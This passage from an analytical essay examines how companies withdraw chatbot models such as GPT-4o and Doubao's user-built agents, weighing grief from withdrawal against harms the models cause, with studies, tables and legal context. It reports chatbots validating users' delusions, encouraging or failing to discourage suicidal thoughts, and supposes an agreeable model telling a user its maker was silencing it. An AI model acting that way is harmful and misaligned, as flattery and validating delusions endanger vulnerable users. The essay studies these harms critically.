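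*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm from users and people who knew them. In almost half of the cases, the chatbot had reportedly validated a delusion. People had typically used the chatbot for about a year, and the harm tended to begin between April and September 2025. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for much of that time, but press coverage may also have led people to report more cases from those months. The reports can't provide a rate of harm because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. The researchers call for studies that follow users over time and relate harm to the release of new models.

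*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how to turn a vague worry into something countable. For suicide and self-harm, it counts the conversations per year in which a user in the United States seeks support and an AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The incidents it could match to this measure were mostly lawsuits, reports of people who had physically harmed themselves, and general accounts of how chatbots behave. These are a small and unusual selection of such conversations.

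The uncertainty is too large for the formula to give a useful answer for GPT-4o. The invented figures used earlier for suicidal users gave a range of about 6 to 312 excess grave harms a year. If a taper prevented the equivalent of 80 grave harms, it could last 13 years at the low end of that range and three months at the high end.

Going back to a one-sided threshold doesn't solve the problem, though, because it needs the same harm rate. It also treats the harm from withdrawal as zero by leaving it out, which is almost certainly wrong for a model that thousands of people say they grieved for.

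The formula can show which unknown matters most. In the worked example, a six-month taper is worthwhile if a bad month has a weight of more than about 1/83. Someone who is sure the weight is far lower doesn't need a better survey of attachment. Anyone unsure about $r$, the share of distress that a taper prevents, could measure it by giving different groups of users different amounts of notice.

Uncertainty also shouldn't be an excuse for delay. The company holds most of the relevant data and earns money while the model stays available, so it is reasonable to expect the company to show that a long taper would help. If it can't, and the evidence of danger is strong, a short taper is a sensible default.

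### Counting the cost before launch

Counting the harm from withdrawal is most useful when a company is deciding whether to release a model, and in what form, because the company can still avoid that harm. Once users are attached to the model, the harm is largely unavoidable, though the company can reduce it.

In the worked example, withdrawing the model abruptly causes the equivalent of 160 grave harms. Spread over about 21 months, which is how long GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT, that adds almost 8 a month to the 16 the model already causes. Leaving it out of the launch decision would therefore understate the harm by about a third. If a slightly less warm version halved the number of attached users, it would prevent the equivalent of 80 grave harms over the model's life, even without a taper. Some users would enjoy that version less, which has to count against it.

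A company could count the harm of withdrawing a model within existing procedures. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commit to setting criteria for which systemic risks are acceptable and using them to decide whether to make a model available. Systemic risks are large-scale ones, such as serious threats to public health, so most grief over a chatbot probably wouldn't qualify. But a company could use the same kind of review for smaller harms.

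Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, argue that developers of mental-health chatbots should plan for discontinuation from the outset and warn users about it when they sign up. They concede that this might weaken the bond that makes the chatbot helpful, although time-limited psychotherapy has lower dropout rates than open-ended therapy. Nobody has tested whether such a warning reduces distress later. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests insurance schemes that would pay to keep a closed service running. A company with more attached users would presumably pay a higher premium, which would give it a reason to limit attachment long before any withdrawal.

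It is hard to forecast how attached users will become. OpenAI may not have foreseen in May 2024 how strongly some people would bond with GPT-4o, but after August 2025 no company can claim to be unaware that this can happen. The first forecast doesn't have to be right, because the company could measure attachment every few months after release and change the design if it was rising faster than expected.

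### Between keeping and removing

There are options between keeping a model for everyone and taking it away from everyone. The co-proxamol committee used two of them when it closed the drug to new patients and told doctors to stop giving it to those most at risk. Closing a chatbot model to new users prevents more people from becoming attached to it and being harmed when it is withdrawn. Protecting high-risk users is harder, because no doctor reviews a ChatGPT subscriber's history, and some of the people in most danger from the model would also suffer most from losing it.

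BMJ's *LLMs and mental health* (2025) describes a similar approach to releasing chatbots, which it calls Dynamic Contextual Certification. A therapeutic chatbot might start with patients who have mild anxiety and reach people with more sensitive conditions only later, under continuing oversight. If companies released models this way, fewer vulnerable people would be relying on a model when its dangers became clear.

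Campaigners have also proposed an intermediate option. In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI either to restore GPT-4o for paying users or to sell a "Legacy Tier" with a daily budget of tokens, the small units of text in which companies measure use. A daily limit would reduce computing costs and might make the model safer by preventing very long conversations, but a user could reach the limit while in distress. A paid tier would also attract the most attached users and give OpenAI a new way to earn money from them.

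Suppose a restricted version of this kind cut the excess harm in the worked example from 16 grave harms a month to 4. A six-month taper would then cause 24 grave harms and prevent 80, so it would clearly be worthwhile. But keeping the restricted version indefinitely would cause 48 grave harms a year, and users would still be distressed when it finally closed.

Kelly and colleagues would rather keep some form of access than end it, however well the ending is planned. That is sensible for a mental-health tool that does more good than harm. If a model causes substantial excess harm, continuing access is hard to justify unless restrictions remove nearly all of the danger, and the company would need to measure whether they do.

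## How to make a withdrawal less harmful

A company that withdraws a model must decide how much notice to give, what users can take with them, and whether anyone can keep using it. No controlled study appears to have tested any of these measures in a real withdrawal. The case for them comes from how therapists end treatment, users' accounts of their losses, and a few withdrawals that companies handled differently.

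### Planned or unplanned, announced or silent

Kelly and colleagues offer the most detailed plan. They use the term "artificial intelligence discontinuation effects", or AI-DICE, for the distress, grief and anxiety that can follow when an AI mental-health tool suddenly ends or gets worse. They classify endings by whether the company planned the change and whether it warned users.

| | Company warned users | Company did not warn users |
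|---|---|---|
| Planned | Guided offboarding, such as a scheduled end date with a taper | Silent discontinuation, such as an update that changes how the system behaves |
| Unplanned | Emergency offboarding, such as a brief warning after a security incident | Abrupt loss, such as a server failure or insolvency |

Functional degradation, which Kelly and colleagues call "zombie AI", can happen in any of these four ways.

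OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o was a silent discontinuation, because the company had planned the launch of GPT-5 but hadn't told users it would remove the old model. The routing of September 2025 was also one. The retirement in February 2026 counts as guided offboarding only because the framework doesn't distinguish 15 days' notice from six months'.

The classification is most useful for showing when a company has to act. An insolvent company may be unable to warn anyone, so its users need a way to save their records before that happens. A company that planned the change months ago had time to warn its users and should have done so.

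### Tapering, closure and high-risk users

For planned endings, Kelly and colleagues recommend "scaffold then fade", in which the chatbot gives a lot of structured support at first and then gradually hands responsibility to the user. As the end date approaches, it replies less often, counts down the remaining time, and helps the user practise coping skills and find other support. Users could also set their own pace. Omar, who relied on his evening conversations to stay well, might talk to the model every second evening for a month while he arranged to see a counsellor.

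If there is no time for a taper, Kelly and colleagues recommend a brief closure process. The company acknowledges that people relied on the service, tells them that distress is a normal reaction, explains why the service is ending and lists places to get help. The chatbot can also summarise what the user has achieved and help them write a coping plan to download. This would cost little and let users say goodbye, which at least one person in Lai's sample of posts had wanted to do.

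Deciding who should deliver the goodbye is harder for a general chatbot than for a therapy tool. A fixed message from the company would be safer than a farewell from the model, though users might find it less comforting. A model as agreeable as GPT-4o might have told Leo that OpenAI was silencing it to stop his secret mission.

For people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression or a recent crisis, Kelly and colleagues suggest a longer taper, earlier referral to human services and, where possible, human oversight. They note that many people use these tools because no clinician is available, so the basic protections have to work automatically. Software could detect explicit signs of danger and offer one-click access to a crisis line. They also want companies to list free and low-cost services for people in rural or poor areas, who may have no other help.

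A longer taper for high-risk users makes sense if the chatbot is helping them. That is a fair assumption for a well-designed therapy tool, but not for a model that is making some of them worse. Omar and Leo are both high-risk users, but Omar may need extra months with GPT-4o, while Leo needs to stop talking to it as soon as someone can support him. A company would have to judge whether the model is helping or harming each person, which a program that only detects signs of distress can't do.

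### The comparison with ending psychotherapy

Much of this advice comes from psychotherapy, in which a good ending is part of the treatment. Therapist and client review what has changed, prepare for difficulties and agree on what the client will do next. Kelly and colleagues cite interviews in which clients who had agreed to the ending felt prepared and saw it as natural, while those whose counsellor had ended the therapy were more often disappointed and worried. They also cite the ethics code for American psychologists, which tells them to end therapy when a client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed. Psychologists normally discuss the ending with the client beforehand and suggest other providers.

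The comparison with therapy has limits, several of which Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. A therapist negotiates an ending with one person, has professional duties to that person and takes part in the relationship. A company usually ends a service for everyone on the same day, often because of cost or policy, whether users are ready or in crisis. Therapy is also meant to end when the client no longer needs it, whereas nobody starts using ChatGPT with a plan to stop. The advice to reach agreed goals before finishing therefore has no obvious meaning for Mia, who simply enjoyed the chatbot's company.

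Kelly and colleagues also claim direct evidence that abrupt endings cause relapse. They write that some users of Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, became depressed again when a trial abruptly ended their access. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) report that trial in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*. They randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks with Woebot or to an ebook about depression. The Woebot group finished with a lower average depression score, 11.1 compared with 13.7 on a 27-point scale. But the researchers measured depression only twice, at the start and two to three weeks later. Showing that symptoms improved and then returned requires at least three measurements, so the trial doesn't support the claim.

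The framework has no direct evidence that ending a therapy chatbot causes relapse, or that a taper would prevent it. Kelly and colleagues say their framework still needs validation. Their advice is a reasonable starting point because most of it is cheap and unlikely to hurt anyone, though the longer taper can do harm if the chatbot is dangerous.

### Why hope can prolong a loss

Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied the problem from the users' side, collecting 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums about AI companions. Of these, 307,717 still had text, and GPT-5 mini flagged 86,551 as possibly about the end or disruption of a relationship with a chatbot. The researchers read about 800 of the flagged posts closely, stopping when two further rounds produced no new ideas. About 84% of the flagged posts came from the Character.AI forum, so the study is mostly about people who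 use dedicated companion apps.

Users wrote very different posts about similar events, and the researchers trace this to how users explained what had happened. Many users saw themselves, the companion and the company's technology as three separate parties. Users who blamed the company typically believed the companion was intact but "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and looked for ways to rescue it. Users who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept its end. Users who gave the chatbot a name and called it "she" or "he" described stronger grief than those who called it "it".

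Users' reactions also depended on whether the loss seemed permanent. Those who thought they could reverse a change kept trying to repair the companion by rewriting prompts, loading old conversations into other services and asking strangers for workarounds. One of them kept feeding archived letters and memories to new chatbots, and each time saw the companion "glitch, and die again". The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

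The researchers explain this with the psychologist Pauline Boss's idea of ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone. Families of missing people can struggle to grieve because grieving feels like giving up. A chatbot that still has the same name, app and saved conversations may be ambiguous in a similar way.

It's plausible that hope causes the repeated attempts at repair, but the posts can't show that it does. People who can't let go may instead persuade themselves that the companion can be recovered. The researchers also note that users who ask for help with a repair tend to reveal that they think it's possible, while users who write about the past often don't say whether they think the loss is final. People who chose to leave a chatbot seemed to find closure more easily, but they may have left because they were ready to.

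Poonsiriwong and colleagues turn their findings into four design principles:

- *Closure, not ambiguous loss.* Make it clear that the relationship has ended, and let users choose the ending where possible.
- *Restoration, not rumination.* Leave room for mourning, and then direct attention to new activities and relationships.
- *Practice, not artificial intimacy.* Present role-play as a rehearsal for dealing with people, and label fictional characters clearly.
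- *Relatedness, not dependency.* Encourage users to contact people they know, so that the chatbot leads back to human company.

The researchers drew mock-up screens for each principle but haven't tested them. The last two principles would mostly have to guide a product's design long before anyone withdraws it. They also depend on users having people to go back to, and the researchers accept that some don't. For the withdrawal itself, the researchers suggest running the old and new models side by side during a transition, and a "sunset mode" in which the companion acknowledges the coming change.

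### Six more months of GPT-4o

Paying users got six more months with GPT-4o after its return in August 2025, but this wasn't a taper, because OpenAI announced no stages and gave the end date late. Altman also said OpenAI would consider usage when deciding how long to keep the older models, which gave attached users a reason to keep choosing GPT-4o instead of getting used to another model.

Users also learned from the return that a removal could be reversed, which is poor preparation for a permanent one if Poonsiriwong and colleagues are right. 量子位 describes the return as the campaign's only victory. On 28 February 2026, two weeks after the final retirement, more than 30 people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters, and supporters were still publishing new proposals in October. They might have campaigned just as long if OpenAI had refused them in August,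 but success gave them a good reason to try again.

Some subscribers surely used the extra months to move to a newer model when it suited them. The share of users who still chose GPT-4o each day, 0.1%, doesn't show how many people moved willingly. According to the petition of 2 February, ChatGPT had spent months switching people to GPT-5 automatically, and anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand.

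When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, it could have set a fixed end date, such as the end of January. Users would have had almost as much time with the model and much longer to prepare for losing it.

### Doubao's eleven days

A larger test of a short, firm deadline came in China in July 2026. Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose AI service, let users build agents, chatbots with a personality and role that the user chooses. In *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) write that Sina Technology reported on 4 July that Doubao would end this feature on 15 July. Users would have extra time after that date to save their agents' details and old conversations.

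Doubao was not the only platform to remove user-built, human-like agents that day. The magazine-style feature *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer") (姜, 2026) reports that at least two large Chinese platforms did so, but doesn't name them. China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect the same day.

The provisions that 姜 quotes would not by themselves have required the removals. One forbids services from excessively indulging users or inducing emotional dependence or addiction, at the expense of their real relationships. Another forbids offering minors virtual relatives or partners. A company could apparently have complied by checking users' ages and changing how agents behaved with adults. But users had created the agents' personalities, so checking every one would have been expensive, and removing the feature was a safer way to comply. The matching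 dates suggest that the measures prompted the removals, while the companies chose how far to go. A month later, the platforms still hadn't responded publicly to the protests.

A short deadline can leave users unprepared, as happened to two people 姜 interviewed. Zhan Wei found out three days after the shutdown, when she opened the app to talk to her agent about a relative who had just died. Cheng Yu, who worked until about one in the morning at her hotpot restaurant, had seen the announcement but never found time to think about it. She was telling her agent that she would be home for dinner when she learned from an error message that it no longer existed.

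Saving an agent was also difficult. Users could take screenshots, or select messages by hand and import them into a separate app, but the platform offered no bulk export. Xiaojing, a graduate student, had talked to her agent for 673 days. She couldn't transfer any of their conversations because another user had created the agent's public persona. She tried to rebuild the character in another chatbot, found its replies incoherent and gave up.

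A woman called Yezi paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of key memories and had her agent running on another service within days. The copy had no sense of time and no longer seemed to have a life of its own, but she was happy to have it. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released a free export tool, which more than 200 people bookmarked. Since one student could build such a tool, the platforms could probably have offered bulk export too.

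### What the Weibo posts can show

Ling and Zou studied how people discussed the Doubao shutdown on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They found 5,372 relevant posts from 1,033 accounts between 15 June and 26 July. They then followed the 114 accounts that posted both between the announcement and the shutdown, and in the 12 days starting with the shutdown. Two people coded the posts for six responses, and a post could mention more than one. The table converts their counts into shares of the posts from those 114 accounts.

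| Response | Before the shutdown (1,719 posts) | After it (1,779 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding that the service stay or return | 42.9% | 44.5% |
| Saving records | 20.4% | 16.3% |
| Moving an agent elsewhere | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| Rebuilding an agent | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Using another service as a substitute | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Continuing to use the agent | 0.3% | 0.7% |

In the main analysis, accounts that wrote more about companionship, shared history or farewell before the shutdown were more likely to post about rebuilding an agent afterwards. For every ten percentage points more of this relational language, the odds that a later post was about rebuilding were about 51% higher (95% confidence interval 20% to 91%), which corresponds to a rise from a typical share of 2.5% to about 3.7%. The odds of a post about saving records were about 15% higher (3% to 27%). Both estimates adjust for how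 often the account had already made the same kind of post. With that adjustment, relational language had no clear link with posts about moving an agent elsewhere.

These results fit the view that attached users want the particular companion and its history, but they describe an unusually vocal group. The 114 accounts averaged 15 posts before the shutdown, compared with fewer than two for the 578 accounts that didn't post again. The researchers also searched for words about saving, moving and keeping agents, which would make those responses look more common than they were. They coded reposts and news reports as well as firsthand posts, and didn't check whether anyone had saved or rebuilt anything.

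The study gives companies a reason to provide a way to save records before they announce a shutdown, because users begin looking for one as soon as they hear the news. It can't show whether eleven days' notice was harmful or whether a month would have been better, because it doesn't measure anyone's mental health and every user faced the same deadline.

### How much notice is enough

Companies have given very different amounts of notice:

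| Withdrawal | Notice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None |
| User-built agents on Doubao, July 2026 | 11 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days |
| Three Claude 3 models, 2025 | About two months |

After the first of these withdrawals, Platformer argued that people deserve "a minimum of several months" to leave one model and try another, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice for the version of GPT-4o they used through the API, so this much notice is practical. Developers need the time to rewrite software, and subscribers who rely on a model every evening may need as much time to adjust.

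Nobody has compared users who got different amounts of notice. Two months' notice didn't prevent mourning for the Claude 3 models, since about 200 people still came to the mock funeral. Notice can only help people who see it and can act on it. Zhan Wei might have missed a two-month warning too if it had appeared only once, while repeated reminders might have reached her even in eleven days. Longer notice could make some users dread the date for longer, or use the model more heavily while they still can.

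Platformer's exception for catastrophic harm is too narrow. A model that drives a few users a month into psychosis isn't a catastrophe in the usual sense, but keeping it available for several more months could do more harm than the notice prevents. As in the taper calculation, the right notice period depends on how dangerous the model is compared with its successor. Several months is a good default for a model that is merely old or expensive, but a few weeks is easier to defend for one causing serious harm, provided that the company immediately blocks the most dangerous conversations.

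### Keeping part of the model

Many users would prefer to keep the model or some part of it. Companies can allow this in several ways, which differ in how much they help users and how much danger they leave in place.

The simplest way to make a withdrawal less harmful is to give paying users longer access. 量子位 reports that Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but let paying users continue with it. This spares attached users most of the loss while the access lasts. But as with the campaign's proposed Legacy Tier, the drawback is that the company earns money from the most attached users. Paid access is therefore a good option for a model with little excess harm, but a poor one for GPT-4o if the allegations against it are true.

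Exporting a persona gives users something that doesn't depend on the old service. Kelly and colleagues suggest that saved conversations could comfort users as a blanket comforts a child away from its parents, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues want companies to provide these conversations in open, readable formats. But the user who kept feeding archives to new chatbots had this kind of export. An export could also carry a delusion to a service with weaker safeguards. If Leo loaded his old conversations into a rival chatbot, the new model would start with months of text that treated his mission as real.

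Even so, people should usually be able to keep what they wrote. A company could reduce the risk by giving users a readable copy of their conversations, plus a short file of preferences and shared facts to use with a new model. Users could still paste in their whole history, but using the short file would be easier and safer.

A company can also preserve a model's weights without giving anyone access. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A model that no one can use can't flatter users, so the main danger is theft, which a company already has to prevent for its current models. Preservation lets researchers study the model later and lets the company reverse a mistaken retirement. However, it doesn't help users who miss the model now, and it could encourage them to wait for a model that never returns.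 If a company making this promise has no plan to restore access, it should say so.

Publishing a model's weights would give users the most. On 7 October 2026, a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's finished weights and keep its training data, methods and internal tools private. OpenAI would then no longer have to run the model. The coalition that in July asked for the March 2025 version argued that publishing the weights would be safe because OpenAI's own August 2024 safety report had rated the model a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously.

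Those ratings don't cover the danger that a model will convince a lonely person that his family is spying on him, which it can do even if it is useless for making a weapon. Once OpenAI had published the weights, it couldn't recall them, route sensitive conversations to a safer model or suspend a dangerous user's account. Anyone could retrain the model to be more flattering and sell it as a companion. Most people would also need another company to run the model for them, and that company could close too.

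The February 2026 petition asked for a licence limited to non-commercial research, which would forbid the worst commercial uses but wouldn't stop people from copying the files. OpenAI could instead let approved researchers study GPT-4o on OpenAI's own computers. This would meet the campaign's request for study and preservation, but users wouldn't get their companions back.

### What the law requires

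Lawmakers have paid more attention to how companion chatbots behave than to how they are withdrawn. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* found in November 2025 that companies faced few expectations or requirements to plan for continuity, help users migrate or wind down ethically. The laws it describes deal with other problems. California requires companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't human, and requires operators to have procedures on suicide and self-harm. Utah has disclosure, privacy and advertising rules for mental-health chatbots. It is unclear which of the EU AI Act's categories would cover companions. The Chinese provisions that 姜 quotes don't cover withdrawals either, although they probably caused several.

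General consumer law comes closer. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a company that makes a continuing digital service more than slightly worse for a consumer must generally give reasonable notice and let the consumer cancel for free. A court would have to decide whether replacing GPT-4o with a newer model counts as making ChatGPT worse. The right to cancel also does little for someone who is upset about losing the model.

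Grieving users would also find it hard to sue in the United States. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* explains that American courts offer few remedies for purely emotional harm. To win, users would have to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe emotional harm and acted in a way that a civilised community would find intolerable. Retiring a model with 15 days' notice is very unlikely to meet that standard. For now, most chatbot users depend for notice and help on the company's policy, which the company can change.
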